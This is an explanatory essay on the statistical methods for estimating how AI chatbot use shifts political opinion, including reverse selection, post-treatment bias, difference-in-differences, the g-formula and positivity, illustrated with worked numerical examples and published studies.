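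Reverse selection is probably strongest on questions about AI itself. The Decoder reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of those who don't. People who distrust chatbots have a reason not to use them, so this difference may have existed before anyone used one. Using chatbots may also have increased trust, and the figures are compatible with both explanations. The figure for everyone is 20%, so an analyst who used non-users to estimate trust without AI would conclude that chatbot use had raised overall trust by 3 points, even if the difference already existed.

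### Choosing a product and asking questions

Political views strongly affect which AI product people choose, at least when the products differ openly in their politics. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT-5.1. They instructed one to take a left-leaning perspective and the other a right-leaning one, and restricted each to news outlets of the same leaning. In one experiment, 293 US adults chose between the chatbots after seeing examples of the outlets each used, such as the *Guardian* or Fox News. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

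The moderates' choices suggest that the left-leaning chatbot's list of outlets also appealed to people who weren't liberal, so part of the liberals' preference for it may not have been political. But liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose it. Commercial chatbots don't usually display a list of partisan sources, so people's politics may affect their choices less outside the experiment. He and colleagues cite preliminary research that found Republicans on X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks instead of the more neutral Perplexity.

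Choices like these can make chatbots look persuasive when they aren't. Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives choose at the rates in the experiment, and 70% of the liberals and 30% of the conservatives support a policy. If neither chatbot changes anyone's mind, support will be about 59% among users of the left-leaning chatbot and 36% among users of the right-leaning one. An analyst who compared the two groups without knowing the users' earlier politics could mistake the 23-point gap for the chatbots' influence.

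He and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 412 people used both chatbots, in random order. Both chatbots changed people's trust in headlines, and whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. This suggests that choosing a like-minded chatbot is better evidence of a person's existing views than of how much the chatbot will influence them, though the experiment measured trust in headlines, not opinions on policy.

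The questions people ask a chatbot may also reflect how settled their views are. In the Scottish survey, 7% of respondents said they had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, and around one in ten had used one to research policies, learn about candidates or check political claims. People who ask for help with their vote are probably undecided, whereas those checking a rival politician's claim probably have a settled view. If an analyst counted only requests for voting help as exposure, the users would mostly be undecided, and non-users with settled views would be a poor guide to how those users would have voted without AI. Existing views can also shape the replies, since a chatbot that has access to earlier conversations may tailor its answers to the user's party.

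### Adjusting for prior opinion

The most direct remedy is to record people's opinions before they first use AI and adjust for them. In the example with no AI effect, the analyst would divide each age group into earlier supporters and opponents. Each of the 300 younger non-users who supported the policy would count as 3,000 / 300 = 10 people, and each of the 700 younger opponents as about 2.9. Among older non-users, each supporter would count as about 1.5 people and each opponent as about 1.1. Nobody has changed their mind, so the weighted non-users include 3,000 younger and 2,000 older supporters, which gives the correct figure of 50% support.

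Comparing users and non-users of the same age who held the same earlier opinion also works if opinions have changed for other reasons. It assumes that the two groups would hold the same opinions today if nobody had used AI. That assumption fails if people take up AI because their views have started to change. Somebody who has just become interested in housing policy might start asking a chatbot about it while also reading, talking to friends and moving towards a new position. Their earlier answer doesn't record that interest, so the analyst would attribute the whole change to AI.

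For many people, an answer from before their first exposure has to come from a survey done before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some long-running panels, in which researchers survey the same people repeatedly, have such answers, but only to questions that were already included. They also have no earlier adult opinion for someone who was 14 then and is a voter now.

Even a genuine earlier answer may be inaccurate, because people misread questions, guess, or answer according to that day's news. Suppose the earlier survey recorded the opposite of what some people thought, at random, while the current survey recorded everyone's opinion correctly. The table shows the estimate after adjustment for age and recorded prior opinion.

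| Earlier answers recorded wrongly | Estimated support without AI | Influence wrongly attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 points |
| 5% | 45.9% | 4.1 points |
| 10% | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 37.3% | 12.7 points |
| 50% (the answers carry no information) | 31.25% | 18.75 points |

A 10% error rate in the earlier answers leaves 40% of the original bias in place. The errors have this much effect because few younger adults supported the policy and did not use AI. Of the 340 younger non-users recorded as earlier supporters, 70 were actually opponents. The analyst weights these 340 people heavily, so the 70 count as nearly 600.

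Asking people several related questions before they use AI, or asking the same question more than once, would reduce the error. A larger sample would not reduce it, because the same proportion of answers would still be wrong.

### Panels and the direction of influence

A panel that follows people after they start using AI can help to show whether opinion leads to use or use leads to opinion. Researchers usually fit two equations:

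later opinion = a + b × earlier opinion + c × earlier AI use

later AI use = j + k × earlier AI use + r × earlier opinion

Here c measures whether people who used AI later changed their opinions more than people who had held the same opinion but didn't use AI. A positive r means supporters were more likely to start using AI later, which is reverse selection. In the example with no AI effect, r is 25 percentage points in each age group and c is zero.

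Researchers have examined the direction of influence in this way for loneliness rather than political opinion. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier afterwards. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. The researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

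The two results could both be right, since feeling isolated and lacking social connection are not quite the same. Measurement error could also explain the difference. If lonely people are more likely to use chatbots and a single question misses some of their loneliness, then chatbot use partly reflects how lonely they already were, and it will seem to predict later loneliness even if it has no effect. A panel on political opinion would have the same weakness if each survey asked only one question about each policy.

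### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers can also apply difference-in-differences, the method behind the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, to users and non-users. They compare how much each group's opinions have changed since before the users started using AI. In the example with no AI effect, neither group's opinions have changed, so the method correctly finds no influence. Random errors in people's answers also bias this method less than they bias adjustment for prior opinion. If both surveys record 10% of answers wrongly, the errors shift each group's average by the same amount both times, and the measured change is still zero.

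Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that users and non-users would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is often implausible when the two groups start at different levels. Suppose a scandal persuades a fifth of all opponents to support the policy, whether or not they use AI. Support among younger users rises from 67.5% to 74%, a gain of 6.5 points. Support among younger non-users rises from 30% to 44%, a gain of 14 points, because more of them were opponents to begin with. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that AI lowered younger users' support by 7.5 points. The same thing happens among older adults.

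Changes-in-changes, which Athey and Imbens introduced in 2006, allows people who start at different points to move by different amounts. Suppose a survey measures support from 0 to 100. To predict what a user who scored 40 before AI would score now without it, the analyst finds where 40 ranked among non-users at the time, say at the 60th percentile. If the non-users' 60th percentile is now 46, the prediction is 46. If 70 ranked at the non-users' 90th percentile, and that percentile is now 72, the prediction for a user who scored 70 is 72. Doing this for all users gives their whole predicted distribution of opinion without AI, not only an average.

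The method assumes that opinion depends on an underlying position, and that without AI, events would have had the same effect on users and non-users at the same position. It also assumes that neither group's mix of positions would have changed. When a question has only two possible answers, the method usually gives a range, because the survey doesn't measure how close each opponent was to changing their mind. For younger users after the scandal, it would put support without AI between 67.5% and 100%.

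| Method | What must be true without AI | Estimate if nobody changes their mind (true figure 50%) | Estimate after the scandal (true figure 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | AI has no effect on average opinion | 50% | 60% |
| Age | Users and non-users of the same age would have the same opinions | 31.25% | 45% |
| Age and prior opinion | Those who also shared an earlier opinion would have the same opinions | 50% | 60% |
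| Difference-in-differences | Users' and non-users' support would change by the same number of points | 50% | 63.75% |
| Changes-in-changes | Events would affect users and non-users at the same underlying position alike | 50% | 56.8% to 72.8% |

Adjusting for prior opinion works in both cases here because the invented data contain no errors and the scandal has the same effect on users and non-users who started with the same opinion. If answers were noisy and opinions stable, difference-in-differences would do better. An analyst with several surveys from before AI can check which assumption looks more plausible, for example by testing whether the opinions of future users and future non-users were already diverging. All of these methods require that other people's AI use has not changed the non-users' opinions.

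### A test on Reddit

A study of Reddit comments shows how much these assumptions can matter in real data. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counted as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They labelled each user liberal, conservative or neutral by their average comment score between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

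Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they took the change in slant in the months around its release on November 30, 2022, and subtracted the change around the same date a year earlier. This is difference-in-differences with an earlier year in place of non-users. The design avoids comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't, and it can pick up effects on people who only read AI-written comments. But it assumes that without ChatGPT, slant would have changed by the same amount in both years.

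They concluded that ChatGPT had polarised the forum, with liberals posting more liberal comments and conservatives more conservative ones. They estimated that the shift was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Their regression results also give the change for each year, with a minus sign meaning a shift in the liberal direction.

| Authors | Change around November 30, 2021 | Change around November 30, 2022 | Difference attributed to ChatGPT |
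|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Neutral | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Liberal and conservative authors hardly moved when ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a deviation from the earlier pattern, not an absolute divergence. The result therefore depends on whether partisans would have moved towards the centre again in late 2022 without ChatGPT.

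The liberal group might have moved differently in the two years even without AI. The period used to label authors ended on December 1, 2021, almost exactly when the "after" period of the comparison year began. A moderate who happened to write about gun violence that autumn could have been labelled liberal, then gone back to writing like a moderate in the winter. Such authors would make the liberal group appear to move towards the centre as soon as the labelling stopped, an effect called regression to the mean. It would already have happened by autumn 2022, so the second year would show no similar movement.

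Short comments make this more likely, because they are a noisy measure of a person's politics. At least half of the comments scored exactly zero. Wang and colleagues found that their scores agreed with those of seven machine-learning classifiers more often than chance, but each classifier explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

The study's checks fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and got the opposite result, with liberal and conservative authors both moving towards the centre. They took this as evidence that the forum was not already polarising, but regression to the mean would also produce this result. They then tried a date six months before the real release. In the comparison year for that test, liberal authors became more liberal and conservative authors more conservative after May 30, 2021, just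 as the labelling period began. Both groups seem to have been most partisan during the months that determined their labels.

Wang and colleagues found the largest shifts among people who commented less often, and attribute this to heavier use of AI. But labels based on a few comments are less reliable, so regression to the mean would also affect these people most. The evidence that they used AI is also open to question, because less active liberals' comments became about 3 words longer only relative to the previous year's pattern. In the ChatGPT year itself, their comments became slightly shorter.

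ChatGPT may still have affected what people posted, but this comparison can't separate its effect from errors in the labels. Changes-in-changes would not solve the problem, because it also uses the previous year's movement to predict what should have happened in 2022. Labelling authors using their comments from June to August 2021 would help, because those months come before both periods being compared. It still would not show how anyone's opinions had changed, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, you can't tell from a comment's text what its author believes.

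## Variables that AI use has already changed

Few surveys include answers from before respondents first used AI. Most measure trust, news habits and political knowledge in the same questionnaire as opinion on the policy, often years after the respondent first used a chatbot. By then AI may have changed those answers too. Adjusting for a variable that exposure to AI has changed causes post-treatment bias ("treatment" is the experimenters' term for exposure).

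To know whether a variable is safe, the analyst has to work out when it took its present value and what caused it. A question about trust in experts could measure any of the following:

| Role of trust | When it took its value | What causes what | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Before AI use | Trust affects both AI use and opinion | Removes bias |
| Mediator | After AI use | AI use changes trust, and trust changes opinion | Hides part of AI's influence |
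| Collider | After AI use | AI use changes trust, and so does something else that is related to opinion | Can create a false influence |

The question may be worded identically in all three cases. Trust can also be both a mediator and a collider, if AI and some unrecorded trait both change trust, which then changes opinion.

### Trust as a mediator

Suppose 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users were alike in every way before AI, so the non-users' answers need no adjustment. Suppose also that AI use has raised the share of users with high trust in experts from 40% to 60%, and that support for a policy is 80% among people with high trust and 30% among everyone else, whether or not they use AI.

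| Group | People | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Users, high trust | 600 | 480 |
| Users, low trust | 400 | 120 |
| Non-users, high trust | 400 | 320 |
| Non-users, low trust | 600 | 180 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The survey shows 55% support overall and 50% among non-users. Without AI, support in the whole population would also be 50%, so AI has raised it by 5 points.

Now suppose the analyst adjusts for trust. Half of the 2,000 people have high trust, so each of the 400 high-trust non-users counts as 2.5 people and each of the 600 other non-users as about 1.7. The estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. This matches the survey, so the estimated influence of AI is zero.

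The weights fail because they match non-users, whose trust AI never affected, to the population's present level of trust, which AI has raised. If AI lowered nobody's trust, 400 of the 600 high-trust users would have had high trust anyway, and the other 200 have it because of AI. Without AI, support among those 600 people would be (320 + 60) / 600, or about 63%, but the analyst assigns them the 80% support found among high-trust non-users. Ignorability holds for the two groups as a whole but does not hold within each trust level.

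Adjustment hides influence equal to the share of people who use AI, times the change in trust among them, times the difference in support between people with high and low trust. Here that is 0.5 × 20 points × 0.5 = 5 points.

A developer who wants the distribution of opinion without AI needs to remove AI's influence by every route, including trust. An estimate of zero would be right for what statisticians call a direct effect, which here is AI's effect on opinion by routes other than trust.

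### Trust as a collider

In the next example, AI has changed nobody's opinion, and trust has no effect on support. Half the users and half the non-users have a trait that the survey doesn't record, such as an interest in science. Support is 80% among people with the trait and 20% among those without it. The trait gives people high trust in experts, and so does using AI.

| Group | People | Supporters |
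|---|---|---|
| Users with the trait, high trust | 500 | 400 |
| Users without the trait, high trust | 500 | 100 |
| Non-users with the trait, high trust | 500 | 400 |
| Non-users without the trait, low trust | 500 | 100 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the survey, support is 50% among both AI users and non-users, and it would also be 50% without AI. But three-quarters of the population have high trust, and among non-users, support is 80% for those with high trust and 20% for those with low trust. An analyst who adjusts for trust therefore estimates that support without AI would be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, and wrongly concludes that AI has lowered support by 15 points.

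High trust identifies non-users who have the trait, but it says nothing about whether a user has it. At the same level of trust, the two groups are therefore different kinds of people. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the error for a randomised experiment. Applied to this case, their result is

apparent effect = true effect + g × (share of users with the trait − share of non-users with the trait)

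where g is the effect of the trait on support, and both shares are among people with the same level of trust. At high trust this gives 0 + 60 × (0.5 − 1) = −30 points. All the users have high trust and they are half the population, so the overall error is 15 points.

Montgomery and colleagues point out that this kind of error can be any size and in either direction, depending on an unmeasured trait. Adjusting for a pure mediator will at worst hide AI's influence, but adjusting for a collider may make AI seem to have an influence it doesn't have.

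### An experiment spoiled by adjustment

Montgomery and colleagues used their own experiment to show how large the damage can be. In April 2017, they recruited 1,234 people online to read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. Participants said on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, then placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

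Most participants leaned Democratic, and the endorsement reduced their support for the judge. The researchers then repeated the analysis, adjusting for the distance between each participant's ideology and where they had placed the judge's.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| Everyone, no adjustment | −0.21 |
| Everyone, adjusted for ideological distance | −0.06 (not clearly different from zero) |
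| Only people who placed her within one point of themselves | +0.26 |
| Only people who placed her further away | −0.46 |

Only the first figure is a sound estimate. The endorsement made people see the judge as more conservative, raising her average perceived position from 3.8 to 4.8. People who felt close to her after reading about Trump were therefore more conservative, at 4.6 on average, than people who felt close to her without reading about him, at 3.7. The researchers had recorded participants' ideology before the experiment, but selecting people by how close they felt to the judge still made the groups differ in ideology.

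This mistake is common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They found that 35 adjusted for a variable the treatment could have changed, or selected people by one. Nine used a variable that their own results showed the treatment had changed. Experimenters at least know exactly when the treatment happened. Montgomery and colleagues suspect the problem is worse in non-experimental studies, which would include surveys of AI users.

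The analyst also cannot rule out the bias by checking that users and non-users have similar levels of trust. AI may have raised some people's trust and lowered other people's, leaving the average unchanged. In an ordinary survey, similar levels could also mean that users started out less trusting and AI raised their trust to about the same level as non-users'.

### Dropping inattentive respondents

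Dropping respondents based on a variable that AI use has changed can cause the same bias as adjusting for that variable. Many researchers drop respondents who fail an attention check. If AI use affects who passes, the remaining users and non-users will no longer be comparable.

Suppose half of 1,000 users and half of 1,000 non-users follow politics closely. Support for a policy is 60% among those who follow politics closely and 40% among the rest, and AI has changed nobody's opinion. Among non-users, only those who follow politics closely read carefully enough to pass the check. All the users pass, because those who would have lost patience have a chatbot explain the questions. After dropping everyone who failed, the analyst has 1,000 users with 50% support and 500 non-users with 60% support. Support in the combined sample is 53%. The analyst takes the non-users' 60% as the level of support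 without AI and concludes that AI has lowered support by 7 points.

Montgomery and colleagues advise experimenters to place every attention check before the treatment. That is impossible in a survey of people who have already used AI for years, so it is usually better to keep inattentive respondents in the sample. If AI use doesn't affect who passes the check, dropping those who fail doesn't bias the comparison, but the result then describes only attentive people.

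Experimenters also use manipulation checks, which test whether participants took in what the experiment showed them. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that dropping people who fail one can cause serious bias. They instead calculate a range for the effect among people who would have passed whichever version they saw. Removing programs that pose as respondents differs from dropping these people, because the programs' answers don't come from members of the population.

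### What experiments show AI can change

Trust in AI is probably the riskiest variable to adjust for. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three written tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

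Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Using AI can therefore improve people's attitudes to it, at least for the length of the survey, about half an hour.

Suppose half the population uses AI, and this has lowered the share of users who see AI as a threat by 10 points. If support for a tax on data centres is 50 points higher among people who see AI as a threat than among those who don't, AI has lowered overall support by 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5 points. Adjusting for whether people see AI as a threat would hide that entire effect. When the question is about regulating AI, people's answers are so closely tied to whether they see AI as a threat that the same adjustment could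 remove nearly all of AI's influence.

Haslberger and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT group placed themselves further to the left on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers usually treat ideology as a stable trait that explains other opinions, and many political surveys adjust for it. The group's ideology may not have really changed. The question followed several about social policy, to which the ChatGPT group had given more left-wing answers, and they may have placed themselves further left to seem consistent. But analysts adjust for the recorded answer, so a change in how people describe themselves is enough to cause bias.

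Whether AI changes political knowledge depends on what people would do without it. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 1,147 UK residents rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

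Participants came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less on the topics they researched. The estimated gain was 0.26 on the study's scale and differed by only 0.02 between chatbot and search engine. Researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views on it, by about the same amount with either tool. If users would otherwise have looked nothing up, AI has changed their political knowledge, and adjusting for that knowledge will hide some of AI's influence. If they would have used a search engine, their knowledge would be much the same without AI. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some search engines also show AI summaries, so participants using search engines may also have seen AI output.

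The trial found no clear change in trust in institutions, experts, media or technology, so the 20-point rise in trust in the mediator example is larger than this evidence supports. The trial doesn't show how years of use would affect trust, because participants spent less than 20 minutes on their research on average.

Knowledge questions are also less reliable when respondents can use AI while answering them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. They randomly gave half the voters a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, and gave the other half the guide itself. Voters then answered questions about a ballot measure with their source open. The guide group got 75.7% of the in-depth questions right, and the chatbot group scored 13.7 percentage points higher. A week later, without either source,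 the two groups did equally well. The study found no clear effect on how people voted, though its estimates were imprecise.

A respondent's score on a knowledge quiz in an online survey may depend on whether they had a chatbot open. The score is then a collider, because both AI use and real knowledge raise it. An analyst who adjusts for the score will match well-informed non-users with users who looked up the answers. Any difference in opinion between well-informed and poorly informed people will then look like an effect of AI.

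The evidence on news habits is thinner. After the quiz, 6.8% of the guide group opened information about another ballot measure, and the chatbot raised that share by 4.8 points, but one click at the end of a survey doesn't show a lasting habit. People also seem to click on fewer websites when a search page includes an AI summary, so a question about how often someone visits news sites could partly measure their exposure to AI.

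Ash and colleagues asked about party, news habits and attitudes to AI before they assigned participants to a source, so they could safely adjust for these variables. In an ordinary survey, the safest variables to adjust for are those AI cannot have affected, such as age, where a person grew up, and any education they finished before they could have used a chatbot. Current occupation is less safe, because AI may have led some people to change jobs.

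### When the variable is also a confounder

Leaving out every variable that AI might have changed can also be a mistake. For example, people's trust today depends partly on how trusting they were before AI, and that earlier trust may have influenced whether they started using it.

Suppose in the mediator example that 50% of users already had high trust before AI, compared with 40% of non-users, and AI then raised the users' share to 60%. The survey still shows 55% support. Without AI, support would be 55% among users and 50% among non-users, or 52.5% overall. The estimate of support without AI is 50% if the adjustment leaves out trust, which is 2.5 points too low, and 55% if it includes present trust, which is 2.5 points too high.

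The true figure may lie outside the range between the two estimates. If 60% of users had started with high trust and AI had lowered this to 50%, support without AI would be 55%. Leaving out trust would still give 50%, and adjusting for present trust would give 52.5%, so both would be too low. To choose between them, the analyst would need to know how trusting users were before AI, which a single survey can't show.

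### Repeated exposure

The problem gets harder when people start and stop using AI over several years. A person's opinion last year may result from their AI use the year before and may also influence whether they use AI this year. It can therefore be both a mediator for earlier use and a confounder for later use.

In the BallotBot experiment, researchers randomised participants' first exposure to the chatbot, but participants could choose whether to return to their source during the following week. About one in seven of those given the chatbot did so, and 67% of them were Democrats, compared with 54% of those who did not return. Later use therefore depended partly on people's politics. Those who returned also did better in the second quiz, which could reflect either the extra use or the kind of people who chose it.

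The same dilemma arose earlier in medicine. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, a drug for HIV. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts whether they will receive the drug and how long they will live, but earlier doses also change the count. Blackwell's *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes* describes the problem in political campaigns. Candidates decide how negative to make their advertising partly based on polls, which earlier advertising has affected.

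*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses a hypothetical group of 15,000 people whose potential outcomes are all known. The exposure can represent AI use in each of two years, and the intermediate variable can represent support for a policy at the end of the first year. Users and non-users were alike before the first year.

| AI use in year 1 | Opinion after year 1 | People | Did not use AI in year 2 | Support now among those who did not use AI in year 2 |
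|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Support | 6,300 | 630 | 90% |
| No | Oppose | 4,200 | 3,360 | 30% |
| Yes | Support | 900 | 180 | 60% |
| Yes | Oppose | 3,600 | 1,800 | 50% |

In the first year, using AI made people much less supportive of the policy. By the end of that year, 20% of users supported it, compared with 60% of non-users. Among the non-users, 90% of supporters started using AI in the second year, but only 20% of opponents did. Support in the whole group is now 58%, but it would have been 66% if nobody had used AI in either year.

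| Treatment of last year's opinion | Estimated support without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 39% | +19 points |
| Adjusted for in the usual way | 59% | −1 point |
| Handled by the g-formula or by weighting for each year | 66% | −8 points |

An analyst who leaves out last year's opinion compares the population with the 3,990 people who never used AI. Only 16% of them supported the policy last year, because most supporters had taken up AI. The estimate of what support would have been without AI is therefore far too low, and AI appears to have raised support when it lowered it.

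The usual adjustment fixes that but repeats the error in the mediator example. It weights the people who never used AI to match the whole population's opinions last year, when support was 48%. Without AI, support that year would have been 60%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that the usual adjustment can also make last year's opinion a collider if some unrecorded trait affects both that opinion and today's.

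### The g-formula, step by step

The g-formula, which the statistician James Robins developed in the 1980s, avoids both errors by working through the years in order.

1. Estimate opinion after year 1 without AI. Support was 60% among people who had not used AI. Users and non-users were alike beforehand, so 60% of the whole population would have supported the policy.
2. Estimate how those people would answer after another year without AI. Among people who used AI in neither year, support is now 90% for last year's supporters and 30% for last year's opponents.
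3. Combine the two. Support without AI is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

In symbols, let A1 and A2 be AI use in each year, let L be opinion after the first year, and let Y(0) be the answer a person would give now without AI in either year. Then

P(Y(0) = 1) = Σl P(Y = 1 | A1 = 0, L = l, A2 = 0) P(L = l | A1 = 0)

The last term in the usual adjustment, P(L = l), is the distribution of last year's opinion in the whole population. The g-formula instead uses the distribution among people who had not yet used AI, so AI cannot have changed it.

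Weighting gives the same answer. Each person who never used AI gets a weight of 1 / (p₁ × p₂), where p₁ is their probability of not using AI in the first year and p₂ is their probability of not using it in the second, given their history up to then. The weight is 1 / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 14.3, for last year's supporters and 1 / (0.7 × 0.8), or about 1.8, for opponents. The 630 supporters then represent 9,000 people, and the 3,360 opponents represent 6,000. With 90% support in the first group and 30% in the second, that gives 8,100 + 1,800 = 9,900 supporters out of 15,000, or 66%.

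A marginal structural model is an equation for how average opinion would depend on the whole pattern of AI use. In this example the correct one is

support = 66% − 14a1 − 4a2

where a1 and a2 are 1 for a year with AI and 0 for a year without, and the effects are in percentage points. If everyone had used AI only in the first year, support would be 52%. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that this equation is separate from the weights, which analysts use to fit it to data. With only two years, the analyst can estimate the no-AI share without such an equation. It becomes useful for comparing many patterns of use, since six periods already allow 64 of them.

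The equation and the weights can be wrong independently of each other. When Shinozaki and Suzuki assumed that AI use had the same effect in both years, they estimated that support would be 57% if everyone had used AI only in the second year. The true figure is 62%. They also calculated the weights from a model that wrongly assumed last year's opinion affected second-year use equally among earlier users and non-users. This lowered the estimate of support without AI from 66% to 62.5%, even though the analysis included every variable it needed.

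Methods like these can also change the conclusions drawn from real data. *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science (2013)* applied them to US elections for senator and governor between 2002 and 2006. It found that negative advertising helped Democrats who were not incumbents, contrary to earlier research and to the results of other methods.

### Which histories the survey needs

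The g-formula requires panel data on AI use in each period and on the opinions and other variables that influenced that use. The data also need to cover the period before first use, because real users and non-users, unlike those in this example, will have differed at the start. To estimate the no-AI distribution, the g-formula uses each person's history only until they start using AI. After that, it uses data from people who had the same history but still have not started.

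Ignorability then has to hold in every period. Among people with the same recorded history, those who start using AI this year and those who don't must be people who would have formed the same opinions without AI. In the example, last year's support and first-year use are enough to make the two groups comparable. In a real panel, the recorded history would probably need to include political interest, news habits and trust. The researcher can adjust for these even though AI may change them later, as long as each is measured before the AI use it helps to explain.

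Annual surveys often can't establish that order. Suppose a woman opposes the policy and doesn't use AI in one survey, then supports the policy and uses AI in the next. She may have changed her mind in March and started using AI in June, or the other way round. If her new opinion led her to AI, the analyst needs to know what she thought just before she started using it. Surveying people every month or two would narrow the gap, and asking when they started would help date their first use, though many people won't remember exactly.

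## When few non-users are left

Weighting, regression adjustment and the g-formula all estimate users' no-AI opinions from similar people who don't use AI. As more people take up AI, fewer such people remain. Positivity is the assumption that every stratum still contains some of them:

P(A = 0 | X = x) > 0

for every combination x that occurs in the population. The probability on the left determines how many people each non-user has to represent. If it is 0.2, each non-user represents 5 people, and if it is 0.002, each represents 500. If it is zero, the stratum has nobody to represent it.

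### Missing from the sample or from the population

A survey can miss a stratum's non-users by chance. If 2% of a stratum doesn't use AI, a survey that reaches 100 people in it has a 13% chance of including no non-users. Epidemiologists call this random non-positivity, and a larger survey would usually fix it.

In other strata, nobody could have been a non-user, which is called deterministic non-positivity. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke. They are not normally eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so hospital records can't show how they would do on the drugs. Similarly, if a course requires students to use a chatbot, interviewing more of those students would not turn up a non-user.

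It is also unclear what a no-AI opinion would mean for these students, a difficulty that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls philosophical. They could have avoided AI only by taking a different course, which might have changed their opinions in other ways.

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* points out that positivity, unlike ignorability, can be checked against the data. But the check doesn't show why a stratum is empty. If a survey finds no non-users among 100 people, the true share could be zero or as high as 3%. To tell which, the analyst has to know something about the people, such as what their course requires.

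### Where non-users are scarce

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports how many US adults use chatbots. The last two columns follow from its 2026 figures.

| Age | Users, 2024 | Users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 | People each non-user represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 58% | 1.7 |
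| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 77% | 1.3 |

The 2026 question, unlike the 2024 one, leaves out people who have given up chatbots, so use probably grew somewhat faster than the table suggests.

Every age group still contains many non-users, so an analyst who needed to adjust only for age would have no difficulty with positivity, even among adults under 30. The difficulty starts with finer divisions. Four age groups, four racial or ethnic groups, two sexes, four regions, three levels of education and three political affiliations make 1,152 strata. Pew's 5,119 respondents would average between four and five people per stratum. If 34% of the population in a stratum are non-users, a sample of four people from it has a 19% chance of including none of them. Use also varies within the broad categories. In Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026), 70% of Asian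 adults used chatbots, compared with 46% of white adults, though the Asian sample included only English speakers.

Broader definitions of exposure also leave fewer non-users. Among adults under 30, 72% read AI summaries in search results, 20% don't and 7% aren't sure. If both chatbots and summaries count as exposure, at most 20% of this age group are clearly unexposed. If reading summaries were unrelated to using chatbots, about 7% would be clearly unexposed (the 20% who don't read summaries times the 34% who don't use chatbots), and each of them would represent about 15 people in the age group.

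Some groups of students have almost no non-users. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 UK undergraduates, in which 95% had used AI for at least one purpose that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition and 92% in the 2025 edition. The 2026 sample therefore had about 53 non-users, each representing 20 students. If their opinions on a policy were evenly divided, the margin of error would be about 13 points, even before the analyst split them by subject or year of study.

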